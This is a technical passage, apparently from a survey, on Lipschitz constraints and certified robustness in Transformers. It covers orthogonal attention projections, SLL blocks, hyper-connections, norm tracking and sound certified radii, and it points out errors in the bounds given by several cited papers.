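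Other designs keep two separate matrices. A sandwich layer has no identity path, and its condition AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I limits the inner width to the sum of the input and output widths, here 1,024. Two orthogonal matrices with a ReLU between them allow the full inner width of 2,048, but the residual sum must be weighted to stay 1-Lipschitz. The SLL is the simplest choice if the block must keep both its identity path and its inner width. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* argues that the residual form counters vanishing gradients better than plain spectral normalisation.

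### Query, key, value and output projections

If W_Q and W_K have orthonormal columns, queries and keys are never longer than the tokens they come from. The score of token i for token j is then at most ‖xᵢ‖‖xⱼ‖/√k in absolute value, where k is the key length. For tokens of length at most R, softmax over n tokens cannot give any single token a weight above

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−2R²/√k)).

This limits how sharp attention can become, but the effect depends on R. With 1,024 tokens and k = 64, the largest possible weight at R = 1 is 0.00125, barely above the uniform weight of 0.00098. A weight of 0.9 requires R to be at least 6. RMSNorm without learned scales gives tokens a length of up to 22.6, and at that length the formula puts no practical limit on the weights.

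Newhouse and colleagues divide the scores by k instead of √k. If the root mean square of the entries in each query and key is at most 1, the scores lie between −1 and 1. With 1,024 tokens, no token can then receive a weight above 0.0072, about seven times the uniform weight.

A learned temperature, a number that multiplies all the scores, can undo the cap. At R = 1, a temperature of 37 is enough to allow a weight of 0.9 again, and for given attention weights it also makes the score path 37 times as steep. The learned scale factors in RMSNorm have a similar effect, since they lengthen the tokens before the projections. So does a bias on the queries, because nothing limits its length. A bias on the keys is harmless because it adds the same number to every score in a row, which doesn't change the softmax output. The cap therefore holds only if the temperature is fixed or has an upper limit.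 Newhouse and colleagues found no principled way to choose the scale of the scores and relied on trial runs.

Orthonormal columns also give all 64 directions in a head equal weight, whereas an ordinary head can learn to compare tokens mostly along a few of them.

With several heads, orthogonality can apply within each head or across all of them. Suppose there are eight heads, each with a 512 × 64 projection block. If orthogonality applies only within each head, every block has orthonormal columns, but different heads may project the token onto the same directions. When all eight blocks are identical, the joined 512 × 512 matrix has a spectral norm of √8, or about 2.8. Orthogonality across heads makes the joined matrix orthogonal, so the heads project the token onto perpendicular subspaces.

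If the query and key projections are orthogonal across heads, the absolute scores for a pair of tokens sum to at most ‖xᵢ‖‖xⱼ‖/√k over all eight heads. The sum can be eight times as large if the projections are orthogonal only within each head, because every head can then reach that value at once.

If the attention weights stay fixed, making W_V orthogonal across heads limits the gain of the joined heads to at most the largest spectral norm among their attention matrices. Orthogonality within heads allows up to √8 times as much. An orthogonal output projection W_O leaves both bounds unchanged. Orthogonality across heads therefore suits W_V, while W_Q and W_K can be orthogonal within heads if the heads need to use the same features. Orthogonality within heads is also faster to compute, since a Björck-Bowie step on eight separate blocks takes an eighth of the work of a step on the joined matrix.

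Many libraries store W_Q, W_K and W_V side by side in one 512 × 1,536 matrix. Orthogonalising that matrix imposes a different constraint:

W_QW_Qᵀ + W_KW_Kᵀ + W_VW_Vᵀ = I.

Each projection is then 1-Lipschitz but generally not orthogonal, because the three must share every input direction. To make the projections orthogonal, the code has to split the matrix first.

### Residual sums

The attention branch still needs a residual sum. Replacing x + f(x) with the weighted average

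(1 − a)x + a f(x), with a between 0 and 1,

changes the bound from 1 + L to 1 + a(L − 1), where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. If f is 1-Lipschitz, so is the average.

Newhouse and colleagues set a to one over the number of residual sums. With 24 sums, a is 1/24, and the network's Lipschitz bound is (1 + (L − 1)/24)²⁴, which is below e^(L − 1). For L = 2, this gives about 2.7, compared with 3²⁴, or about 280 billion, for ordinary sums. The bound is still very large when L is large. If every branch had a constant of 1,000, the weighting would lower the bound from about 10⁷² to 10³⁹.

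In return, each layer contributes less. After 24 averages, the original input keeps a weight of (23/24)²⁴, or 36%, and no branch has a weight above 1/24. The average equals (1 − a)(x + c f(x)), where c = a/(1 − a), which is 1/23 here. If a normalisation follows, it almost completely removes the factor 1 − a, so the average acts like an ordinary residual sum with a much smaller branch. Each layer can also have its own trainable a if a sigmoid keeps it between 0 and 1. In a network with SLL blocks, only the attention sums need such weights.

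### Doubly stochastic hyper-connections

Hyper-connections replace the residual sum with several parallel streams, and in this setting a constraint on one part of the block has reached very large Transformers. Each token has n vectors instead of one, stored as the rows of a matrix X. A layer F, which is attention or a feed-forward block, updates them by

X′ = HX + h_post F(h_pre X).

The row vector h_pre combines the streams into one input for F, the column vector h_post writes the output back to each stream, and the n × n matrix H mixes the streams.

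*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, constrains H to be doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, so its spectral norm is at most 1. Products of doubly stochastic matrices are also doubly stochastic. With a single stream, H must be 1, which gives the ordinary residual sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters that also uses this constraint.

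The software computes H by exponentiating a matrix of unrestricted numbers and then running 20 iterations of the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, each of which rescales the columns and then the rows. Because the last step rescales the rows, they sum to 1 up to rounding, but the columns sum to 1 only approximately. In a model with 27 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues multiplied the mixing matrices of successive layers and measured the largest row and column sums. These peaked near 3,000 without the constraint and at about 1.6 with it. A non-negative matrix with row sums of 1 and column sums up to 1.6 has a spectral norm of at most √1.6, or about 1.26.

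*mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) removes this error by building H directly as a weighted average of permutation matrices. Four streams have 24 possible permutations, so a softmax over 24 numbers gives the weights.

Li, Sha and Yang (2026) prove in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* that doubly stochastic mixing preserves the average of the streams but multiplies their differences by at most 1 − nδ per layer, where n is the number of streams and δ is the smallest entry of H. With four streams and δ = 0.02, at most 8.2% of a difference remains after 30 layers. Information from early layers therefore reaches late layers almost entirely through the average. Permutations are the only doubly stochastic matrices that preserve all differences.

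Li and colleagues also link this shrinkage to the Sinkhorn-Knopp error. Near the solution, each round multiplies the error by the square of H's second singular value. If that value is 0.92, about 3.6% of the error remains after 20 rounds, but if it is 0.99, 67% remains. The algorithm is therefore least accurate for the mixing matrices that best preserve differences between streams. *oHC* (2026) instead uses orthogonal 4 × 4 matrices, which preserve the length of every combination of streams.

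Even apart from attention, the constraint does not make the whole update 1-Lipschitz. The spectral norm of H limits how much the mixing can amplify a change in the streams only if H stays fixed, but DeepSeek computes H from the streams, so HX multiplies two functions of the input. Suppose two streams hold 10 and −10, and H has 1 − t on the diagonal and t elsewhere. The outputs are then 10 − 20t and −10 + 20t. If a change in the input raises t from 0.1 to 0.2, the change in t alone moves each output by 2, however small the input change was.

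The read and write weights also affect the Lipschitz bound. The entries of h_pre lie between 0 and 1, and those of h_post between 0 and 2, so with four streams the vectors can have lengths of almost 2 and 4. Even with all three mappings fixed, the triangle inequality then gives a bound of 1 + 8L for a layer F with Lipschitz constant L.

*Motif 3* (2026) describes a problem with these weights in a model with 314 billion parameters. Write weights above 1 repeatedly amplified the outputs of successive layers, and very large activations accumulated. Motif Technologies gradually lowered their upper limit from 2 to 1 during training, which reduces the bound to 1 + 4L. This supports constraining hyper-connections to stabilise training, but neither model's constraints provide a certificate.

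### Normalisation and dropout

Standard normalisation limits the length of the tokens but can have a gain in the hundreds. CenterNorm avoids this by subtracting the mean of each token's entries without dividing by their standard deviation. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LIPSHIFT*, use it in an image network that resembles a vision Transformer but shifts channels between positions instead of using attention. They bound CenterNorm's Lipschitz constant by D/(D − 1) for tokens with D entries and round this to 1. No rounding is necessary for the formula they print, because subtracting the mean is an orthogonal projection. The constant is therefore at most the largest absolute scale factor, and exactly that when the scale factors are all equal.

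CenterNorm does not limit the length of the tokens, so attention after it has no finite constant. Another option is to shorten only the tokens longer than R:

z = x · min(1, R/‖x‖).

Projecting each token onto a ball of radius R is 1-Lipschitz, because projection onto a convex set never increases distances. It also gives the attention layer that follows a finite Lipschitz constant for a given number of tokens. Unlike RMSNorm, it doesn't lengthen short tokens. The block needs this projection before every attention layer because attention can lengthen tokens even when its projection matrices are orthogonal. For example, if eight heads each select a different token, their concatenated output can have length √8 R.

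Newhouse and colleagues remove normalisation entirely and rely on constrained weights to keep activations small.

The proof that an SLL is 1-Lipschitz requires the residual path and the feed-forward branch to use the same x. In many Transformers, the branch receives a normalised token while the residual path carries the original one. With W = T = 1, no bias and an RMSNorm with ε = 0.00001 inside the branch, the block x − 2 ReLU(x/√(x² + ε)) has a slope of about −631 just above zero. To keep the bound, one can omit the normalisation or apply a 1-Lipschitz one to the input of the whole SLL.

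To account for dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, Menon and colleagues multiply their network's Lipschitz constant by 1 − p at inference, where p is the dropout rate. This is valid only if the code scales the activations by 1 − p at inference. Common libraries instead rescale during training and leave activations unchanged at inference. With such a library and p = 0.1, the correction would make certified radii about 11% too large.

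### Embeddings

For images, the patch embedding is a linear layer whose weight matrix can be orthogonal. A 16 × 16 colour patch has 768 numbers, and the layer maps these 768 dimensions to 512, discarding 256. Non-overlapping patches use each pixel once, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz for the whole image. If each pixel appeared in up to four patches, the Lipschitz bound would be 2.

Position vectors and a learned class token don't affect the Lipschitz constant, because position vectors cancel in the difference between two inputs and the class token adds a row that is the same for every input. Both do affect the norms of the tokens that attention receives. Pixel scaling changes the constant. For example, dividing pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25 multiplies it by 4, and a certificate stated in original pixel units must include this factor.

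For text, the embedding is a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. Because its input is discrete, the useful constraint is a limit on the length of these vectors. Newhouse and colleagues cap each vector's RMS at 1, which limits its length to 22.6 at width 512. Replacing one token can then move the token matrix by up to 45, so a 1-Lipschitz network would need a margin of 64 to certify against every such replacement. Shorter embeddings reduce this distance, but they also reduce how far apart the network can place its scores.

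### The classification head

To classify an image, the network turns the token matrix into one vector. Selecting the class token has Lipschitz constant 1. Averaging n tokens has constant 1/√n. Changing one token moves the average by 1/n of that change, and the ratio rises to 1/√n when all tokens change by the same vector. For 196 tokens, the constant is 1/14, so the network can multiply the average by 14 and remain 1-Lipschitz.

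The final linear layer has one weight vector per class. If there are no more classes than dimensions, these vectors can be orthonormal, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 512, they cannot be orthonormal. The weight matrix can still have all singular values equal to 1, but then the class vectors have a root-mean-square length of only 0.10, which keeps most scores small.

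Last-layer normalisation instead scales each class's weight vector to length 1. Menon and colleagues use it and report that it helps most when there are many classes. Each score is then 1-Lipschitz, although the full score vector may not be. The certificate can still be computed directly from pairs of classes. The gap between the scores of classes c and j has Lipschitz constant ‖w_c − w_j‖, so the certified radius is the minimum, over all rival classes j, of the gap divided by ‖w_c − w_j‖. This constant can reach 2, but it is small for classes with similar weight vectors.

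The output head also needs a suitable scale for training. If the scores for 50,000 words all lie between −1 and 1, softmax cannot give any word a probability above about 0.00015. Multiplying the scores by 8 raises this limit to 0.994 without changing the certified radius. Newhouse and colleagues use a scale of 8 in a network with a Lipschitz bound of 10, so most of that bound comes from the head's scale.

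### One complete block

The block below combines CenterNorm, projections orthogonal across heads, a weighted residual sum and an SLL. Each mark describes its line as a function of that line's inputs, with the trained weights fixed. Replacing the first line with the length limit R would give both unbounded lines finite Lipschitz constants for a given number of tokens.

```
# X: n x 512 token matrix; 8 heads; k = 64; 0 < a < 1
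# W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O: 512 x 512 orthogonal matrices
# W: 512 x 2048; b and q: 2048 entries each, all q > 0
# T[i,i] = sum over j of |W^T W|[i,j] * q[j] / q[i], stored

Z = X - mean of each row                  # bounded by 1
Q = Z W_Q;  K = Z W_K;  V = Z W_V         # bounded by 1 each
split Q, K and V into 8 heads             # bounded by 1

for each head i:
    S_i = Q_i K_i^T / sqrt(k)             # UNBOUNDED
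    P_i = softmax of each row of S_i      # bounded by 1/2
    M_i = P_i V_i                         # UNBOUNDED

A = join(M_1, ..., M_8) W_O               # bounded by 1
Y = (1 - a) X + a A                       # bounded by 1
output = Y - 2 ReLU(Y W + b) T^-1 W^T     # bounded by 1
```

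## What is guaranteed when only part of the network is constrained

The block at the end of the previous section has two lines without a global Lipschitz bound, both inside attention. The guarantee that remains for the whole network depends on where such unconstrained layers sit and on how large the norms of the tokens entering them can get.

### A constrained first part

Split the network into a first part g and a last part h, so that F(x) = h(g(x)). If g is 1-Lipschitz, then

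‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖,

so a perturbation is no larger when it reaches h than it was at the input. How far the output then moves depends entirely on h. With the tokens 0, 10 and −10, for example, g can pass on a change of 0.1 in the first token without enlarging it, and an attention head in h still moves its output by 5.8.

Constraining only the first part of a network to be 1-Lipschitz does not limit which functions the whole network can compute. The identity map is 1-Lipschitz, so adding an identity layer in front of any network gives it a 1-Lipschitz first part without changing its output. A square orthogonal first layer Q is no more restrictive, because the rest of the network can begin by multiplying by Qᵀ, which undoes Q.

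The constraint on g is useful only with a Lipschitz bound on h. If h has Lipschitz constant L within distance r of g(x) and the margin is M, the certified radius at the input is the smaller of r and M/(√2 L). If g had Lipschitz constant 10 instead of 1, this radius would be divided by 10.

### A constrained last part

If h is 1-Lipschitz and g is unconstrained, the margin certificate applies to the internal representation z = g(x). With a margin of 2.83, the prediction cannot change as long as z moves by less than 2.83/√2, or about 2.

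This becomes an input radius only if g has a known local Lipschitz constant. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most L_g for inputs within distance r of x, the input radius is the smaller of r and 2/L_g. For L_g = 50 and r = 0.1, the input radius is 0.04. If the constant of 50 holds only within 0.01 of x, the input radius is 0.01.

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a certificate of this kind for text classifiers. WARP corrects a trained Transformer's mistakes by changing the weights W of the dense layer just before the classification head W_c, using a quadratic program that raises the margin on each repaired example above a chosen minimum. With a 1-Lipschitz activation in between, the two layers have a Lipschitz bound of L = ‖W‖‖W_c‖, and Theorem 3.3 gives a certified radius of M/(2L) for an example with margin M. The derivation assumes that a perturbation δ changes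 the margin by at most L‖δ‖, but the change can be as large as √2 L‖δ‖. The radius is still valid because the theorem divides by 2L, but it is about 30% smaller than necessary.

However, δ in this theorem perturbs the vector that enters the repaired layer, not the text. The earlier blocks contain ordinary attention, and Hsu and colleagues give no Lipschitz constant for them, so the theorem does not cover the word substitutions that fooled the classifier. One could run the earlier blocks on an altered sentence and check whether its representation stays within the radius, but running the whole network would show directly whether the prediction changes. The radius is more useful against errors that arise at the repaired layer's input, for example from storing activations at low precision.

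A radius in representation space is also hard to interpret by itself. If h is linear and has no bias, multiplying the output of g by 100 multiplies the margin and the radius by 100, but the classifier is no more robust to changes in its input. The ball around z can also contain vectors that no nearby input produces, which can make the certificate pessimistic. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes the same problem in certificates that turn an input ball of radius ε into an output ball of radius Lε.

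### Constrained layers alternating with attention

In a Transformer, unconstrained attention layers alternate with the constrained layers, so their Lipschitz constants remain in the product that bounds the whole network. Suppose that each attention branch has Lipschitz constant 2 on the tokens it can receive, and that an SLL replaces each feed-forward block and its residual sum. With its ordinary residual sum, attention contributes a factor of 1 + 2 = 3, and the SLL contributes a factor of 1, so 12 blocks have a bound of 3¹² = 531,441. Ordinary feed-forward branches with constant 5 and residual sums would multiply this bound by 6¹², or about 2.2 billion.

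The table also includes a weighted residual sum around attention, (1 − a)x + a f(x) with a = 1/12. Its Lipschitz bound is 1 + 1/12 when f has Lipschitz constant 2.

| Feed-forward part | Attention sum | Bound for 12 blocks | Radius at margin 2.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, branch constant 5 | ordinary | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| SLL | ordinary | 531,441 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| SLL | weighted | 2.6 | 0.77 |

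The SLLs remove most of the bound, but the radius becomes useful only when the attention branches have small weights as well.

An attention constant of 2 is also very optimistic. *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026) gives an average token norm of 20 and about 200 tokens for a vision Transformer. For R = 20, keys of length 64 and orthonormal projections, Castin and colleagues' printed theorem bounds one head's constant by about 2,450. Twelve such heads with SLLs have a bound of about 5 × 10⁴⁰ with ordinary sums and 6 × 10²⁷ with weighted ones. The actual bounds would be higher because R must cover the largest token norm, not just the average.

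### Carrying a norm bound through the network

Constrained layers also help indirectly, by limiting how long the tokens can get before they reach attention. If f is 1-Lipschitz, then

‖f(x)‖ ≤ ‖x‖ + ‖f(0)‖.

An orthogonal layer without a bias never lengthens a token, and an SLL lengthens it by at most ‖2WT⁻¹s(b)‖. Each attention head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it is no longer than the longest of them. If the projections are orthogonal and the tokens have length at most R, each head's output also has length at most R, however large the head's Lipschitz constant is.

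One can therefore carry a norm bound through the network:

1. Start with a bound R on the length of every token after the embedding, including its position vector.
2. At each attention layer, put the current R into a local attention bound and record the result.
3. Update R for the attention sum and for the SLL that follows.
4. At the end, multiply the recorded constants, with the adjustments for residual sums.

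With H heads that are orthogonal across heads, the joined output can have length up to √H R. An ordinary residual sum then multiplies R by up to 1 + √H, and a weighted sum multiplies it by up to 1 + a(√H − 1). The table shows how much R can grow over 12 blocks with SLLs and no biases.

| Attention sum | One head | Eight heads |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 4,096 times | 9.9 million times |
| weighted, a = 1/12 | none | 5.5 times |

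The score path's bound grows with R², so a 5.5-fold increase in R makes the bound about 30 times as large. Ordinary feed-forward blocks can increase R far more. Without normalisation, a branch with constant 5 can make a token six times as long in each block, or 363 million times as long by the twelfth attention layer, and R² grows by the square of that factor. The SLLs' effect on R can therefore matter more than the factor they remove directly from the product.

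A network can have a finite Lipschitz constant on a closed and bounded set of inputs even if none of its layers are 1-Lipschitz. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (Brown, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) proves this by applying each block to this set in turn and multiplying the blocks' Lipschitz constants, each taken on the set that the block receives. The result covers ordinary Transformers with a fixed length, a fixed attention mask and a normalisation that includes ε. It shows that a constant exists but does not provide a practical way to compute a small one. Norm tracking replaces each set with a ball, which is easy to compute but can be much larger than the set.

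Normalisation resets R at every block, so R doesn't need to be tracked, but the normalisation's own gain then enters the product. Castin and colleagues suggest bounding RMSNorm and the attention after it together, by folding the normalisation's scale into the projections and using their attention bound with R = 1. The resulting bound covers only the attention, not the normalisation's gain. Shortening only the tokens longer than R avoids this gain.

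### A radius that stays inside its own ball

The last step of norm tracking is easy to get wrong. Suppose that the whole network has local Lipschitz constant

L(R) = 1 + R²

when no token is longer than R. This formula is a simple stand-in for a real bound, with the same quadratic growth. Take an input with R = 1 and a margin of 2.83. Since L(1) = 2, the usual formula gives a radius of 2.83/(2√2), or 1.0.

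This radius is invalid because a perturbation of length 1 can stretch a token from length 1 to length 2, where the constant is 5. For example, the input could be a single number x, with the vector of two class scores moving straight towards the rival class at a rate of 1 + x². If x starts at 1, the margin falls to zero at x ≈ 1.70, so the prediction changes after a distance of about 0.70, well inside the claimed radius. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) calls a certifier sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, so the formula with L(1) is unsound by this definition.

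A perturbation of length r keeps every token within length R + r, so the constant L(R + r) does apply. The certified radius is then the smaller of r and M/(√2 L(R + r)). As r grows, the second number falls, so the best choice makes the two equal:

r(1 + (1 + r)²) = 2.

The solution is about 0.57. Any smaller r is also valid, so it is safe to round down. Repeatedly inserting the last radius into the formula is less safe, because the results alternate above and below 0.57. Starting from r = 0, they are 1.0, 0.4, 0.68, 0.53 and 0.60. A program that stops after the third step returns 0.68, which this argument does not justify.

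This certificate uses the largest constant along the whole path, although the token reaches its greatest length only at the end. If L(R) bounds the derivative for tokens of length up to R, one can add up the bound along the path instead. After a distance t, no token is longer than 1 + t, so the scores move by at most

r + ((1 + r)³ − 1)/3

over a distance r. Setting this equal to 2 gives a radius of about 0.699, which is exact for the one-number example.

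The argument needs a convex set because it follows the straight line between two inputs. *GREAT Score* (2023) includes convexity when it defines a local constant as the largest gradient norm on a closed and bounded set. Castin and colleagues state the corresponding rule for any open connected set, but it fails on some of these sets. On a ring with a thin slit across it, for example, the angle around the ring has a moderate gradient everywhere but differs by nearly 360 degrees between neighbouring points on opposite sides of the slit. A ball of tokens is convex, so norm tracking avoids this problem.

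For images, R does not need to be enlarged, because pixel values have a fixed range and a single R can cover every valid image, perturbed or not. A 16 × 16 colour patch with values between 0 and 1 has length at most 27.7. But this R is a worst case over all images, and a bound tailored to the input is often smaller. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) describes the usual trade-off, in which local constants can give tighter certificates than global ones but take much longer to compute. Dot-product attention has no global constant, so a Transformer that uses it needs some kind of local bound.

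### How training can move sensitivity into the free layers

Training adjusts all the layers together, so limiting the gain of some can increase the gain of others. Suppose f(x) = uvx, where u and v are trainable, and the task requires a slope of 5. If a constraint keeps v at 1 or below, training can still reach that slope with u = 5 and v = 1, so the constraint changes which layer provides the gain without reducing the total.

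Attention can do the same. If a query q attends to two other tokens, 1 and −1, with all projections equal to 1 and a temperature t that multiplies the scores, the output is tanh(tq). Its slope at zero is t, so setting t to 5 produces the required slope. If the temperature is fixed at 1, longer tokens have the same effect. With tokens a and −a, the output is a·tanh(aq), which has a slope of 5 at zero when a is √5, or about 2.24. Learned scales in a normalisation, biases and embeddings can all lengthen tokens.

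A loss that rewards large margins encourages such changes, because the margin grows with the network's total gain. How large these changes become depends on the task and on weight decay. A low Lipschitz constant in the feed-forward layers is therefore not evidence of a low constant for the network, and the whole network must be measured to determine whether its sensitivity fell.

### Tests that give lower bounds

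Power iteration also works on the Jacobian J of a whole network, the matrix of all derivatives of the output with respect to the input, evaluated at an input X. It needs only products with J and Jᵀ, which automatic differentiation computes without storing J. Each round takes a perturbation U of length 1, records ‖JU‖, and uses Jᵀ(JU), rescaled to length 1, as the next U.

Every value of ‖JU‖ along the way is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any region around X. The final value usually equals the spectral norm of J at X, but the Lipschitz constant of the region may be much larger. For instance, the head in the scalar example above has a derivative of 0.75 at 0.5 but 67 at 0. A better test also searches over inputs, for example by gradient ascent on ‖JU‖.

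Measuring the Jacobian norms of each attention branch, each feed-forward block and the whole network, with and without the constraint, can show whether sensitivity has shifted. If the feed-forward norms fall from 5 to 1 while the attention norms rise and the norm of the whole network stays the same, the constraint has only moved the sensitivity. The networks compared should be equally accurate and have similar margins, since a network that fits its data poorly may have a small Jacobian for that reason alone.

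Attacks give another lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If a perturbation of length ρ removes a margin of M, the scores have moved by at least M/√2, so the constant is at least M/(√2 ρ). For example, if an attack of length 0.1 removes a margin of 2.83, the constant is at least 20. A claimed constant of 3.5 for the same region would then mean that the proof or the code has an error, although a failed attack would not confirm the claim.

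Adversarial training does not provide the missing guarantee. Brau and colleagues point out that it only approximates the worst perturbation at each step, so it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Exact verification is rarely practical either because, as they note, it is NP-complete even for plain ReLU networks. A partly constrained Transformer may therefore be robust without anyone being able to prove it.

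### A constrained Transformer head in ROAD

In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) prove a conditional bound for a Transformer that is part of a larger, otherwise unconstrained network. They train a one-step image generator against a critic that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The critic passes each image through a frozen vision Transformer, mixes the resulting tokens with random linear maps, and feeds them to four small trainable Transformer heads. The constraints apply only to these heads, which are the last part of the critic.

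Spectral normalisation keeps the norm of every learned linear map in a head at about 1. Cosine attention scales each query and key to length 1 before comparing them and multiplies the result by a learned temperature of at most 100. Learned scales on the residual branches start at one over the number of blocks. For tokens with a fixed text prompt, and leaving out the factor for attention to that prompt, the Lipschitz bound is

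Λ = c Π (1 + a c L_A)(1 + a′ c L_F),

where the product runs over the blocks. Here a and a′ are the largest residual scales in each branch, L_F is at most 1.13 because of GELU, and c = w/√ε is the gain of RMSNorm with largest learned scale w. For N tokens of width d and a temperature of at most s, the attention constant is

L_A = √N (1 + s w √(Nd) / ρ).

The number ρ is a minimum length for every query and key before normalisation, but the architecture does not enforce it. The bound grows without limit as ρ approaches zero, because scaling a very short vector to length 1 greatly enlarges any change in it. Li, You and Huang acknowledge this limitation. They also note that w and the residual scales are trainable, so the bound changes during training, and that the bound must include any spectral norm above 1 that remains after power iteration.

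For 256 tokens of width 768, with w = 1, ρ = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the bound Λ at initialisation is about 2.5 × 10¹³ for a head with one block and 2 × 10⁴¹ for a head with four. Li, You and Huang also derive an initial bound independent of depth, but it contains e raised to the power c(L_A + L_F), which is about 224 million here.

The minimum length ρ also limits the radius. With c = 316, the bound allows a perturbation of 4/316, about 0.013, to shrink a query in the first block from length 5 to length 1. A certificate that assumes ρ = 1 is therefore invalid beyond that distance, for the same reason that the radius computed from L(1) is invalid. Extending the bound to images would also require constants for the random mixing and the frozen encoder. The mixing is linear, so its constant is its spectral norm, but the encoder uses ordinary attention.

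The constraints did help in training. An ordinary Transformer head collapsed, while the constrained head reached an FID of 14.54, compared with 19.02 for a convolutional head. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Li, You and Huang tested the three controls only together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. A worst-case bound of 10¹³ or more does not explain the improvement.

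Li, You and Huang control the sensitivity of the whole critic with a penalty on its Jacobian J at real images. A common alternative penalises only the gradient of the average output score, which does not restrict changes that cancel in the average. The same problem would affect a test of a classifier, because the gap between two class scores does not depend on their average. Li, You and Huang instead estimate the squared Frobenius norm of J from a vector v of random signs, since ‖Jᵀv‖² equals it on average. This takes one backward pass per image, and the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. However, the result is an estimate at sampled images, not a bound for the regions around them.

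### What a bound in embedding space means for text

Most points in a certified ball around a sentence's token vectors correspond to no text. The ball covers a word substitution only if the new token's vector is close enough to the old one. With several substitutions, the squared distances add up, so six replacements, each at a distance of 0.4, move the token matrix by 0.98.

Discreteness also helps because every token vector comes from the same finite table, so one R can cover the original sentence and all substitutions. The straight line between two sentences then stays inside the ball, so R does not need to be replaced with R + r. In the example with L(R) = 1 + R², if R = 1 covers the whole table, the radius of 1.0 is valid for substitutions but not for arbitrary vectors. Ignoring position vectors, two embeddings of length 1 are less than 1.0 apart if their cosine similarity is above 0.5.

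Trying every single-token substitution is often feasible, since a sentence of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 give a million variants. Two substitutions give about 475 billion, so a certificate is most useful against several changes at once. Insertions are much harder to cover with a certificate, because adding a word at the start of a padded sentence shifts every later token by one row. If neighbouring embeddings are typically 1.41 apart, shifting 20 of them moves the token matrix by about 6.3.

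Embedding distance is also an imperfect measure of meaning. Words with opposite meanings can appear in similar contexts and have similar vectors, so a certificate may guarantee the same prediction even when swapping one word for the other changes the right answer.

The bound must also account for the norms of all the token vectors. *LAWS* (Magarshak, 2026) proposes reusing stored computations for similar prompts, based on a Lipschitz bound with respect to token embeddings. The attention constant printed in the paper includes the norm of the values but not that of the keys. For the tokens 0, 10 and −10 with all projections equal to 1, the constant is 6 but the true derivative is 67, so a guarantee based on it would be unsound.

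For a language model, one can bound the change in the next-word distribution rather than in a predicted class. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* does this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Let B be the length of the longest output word vector and L_f the Lipschitz constant of the map from token embeddings to the final context vector. If two contexts are a distance D apart, the KL divergence between the model's predictions is at most 2BL_f D. For a Transformer, this bound requires the input norms to be bounded.

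With B = 1, L_f = 2 and D = 0.4, the bound on the KL divergence is 1.6. This is large, since a word's probability could fall from 1 to 0.2. A sharper bound holds for small changes. No score can change by more than BL_f D = 0.8, and the KL divergence is at most half the square of that, 0.32, which corresponds to a fall from 1 to about 0.73.

If the model always picks the most likely next token, the margin certificate applies at every step of its answer. As long as the chosen tokens stay the same, the altered context differs from the original only in the prompt. A change to the prompt within the smallest certified radius among the steps therefore leaves the whole answer unchanged.

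## Bounding or replacing attention to constrain the whole network

Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if token norms are bounded throughout the network, but the constant grows with the square of that bound. Several designs avoid this growth by changing how attention computes its weights. Others replace attention with fixed linear maps that mix tokens and are easy to make 1-Lipschitz.

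### L2 attention

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, who proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention has no global constant, also proposed a replacement. Their L2 attention compares tokens by distance instead of by inner product. The score of token i for token j is

−‖W_Qᵀxᵢ − W_Kᵀxⱼ‖² / √k,

with the same matrix for queries and keys, W_K = W_Q. A softmax turns the scores into weights as usual.

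Because the two matrices are equal, each token is at distance 0 from itself and gives itself its highest score. Any other token that receives much weight must therefore be close. Suppose the other n − 1 tokens all have score −s. The average of s under the weights is then

s(n − 1) / (eˢ + n − 1).

This quantity is small when s is small, because the tokens are close, and when s is large, because distant tokens get almost no weight. Its largest value is the c that solves c·e^(c+1) = n − 1, which grows slightly more slowly than log n. For 1,024 tokens, c is about 4.4. This maximum limits how far the averaged tokens can spread, and that spread makes dot-product attention steep.

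The argument fails with separate matrices. With W_Q = 1, W_K = 2 and k = 1, a token at 100 has a score of −10,000 for itself but −100 for tokens at 45 and 55, so it splits nearly all its weight evenly between two tokens that are 10 apart. Multiplying every token by the same larger factor widens the gap and keeps the even split, so the spread has no limit.

L2 attention also multiplies the averaged tokens by W_QW_Qᵀ/√k before applying W_V. The distances depend only on the directions that W_Q keeps, so two tokens could be far apart in another direction and still split the attention weight. The extra matrix removes those other directions from the output.

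For inputs of any length, Kim and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant in the Frobenius norm by

√(n/k) (4c + 1) ‖W_O‖ (Σ ‖W_Q‖²‖W_V‖²)^(1/2),

where the sum runs over the heads. The power of ‖W_Q‖ should be 4, not 2. With one token, k = 1, W_Q = 2 and the other matrices equal to 1, the layer multiplies its input by 4, but the printed bound is 2. For orthonormal W_Q the two versions agree. The bound grows like √n log n. If one measures distances by the largest entry instead, it grows only like log n.

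For the tokens 0, a and −a, with all matrices equal to 1, the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token never exceeds 1.65 under L2 attention, whereas under dot-product attention it reaches 67 at a = 10.

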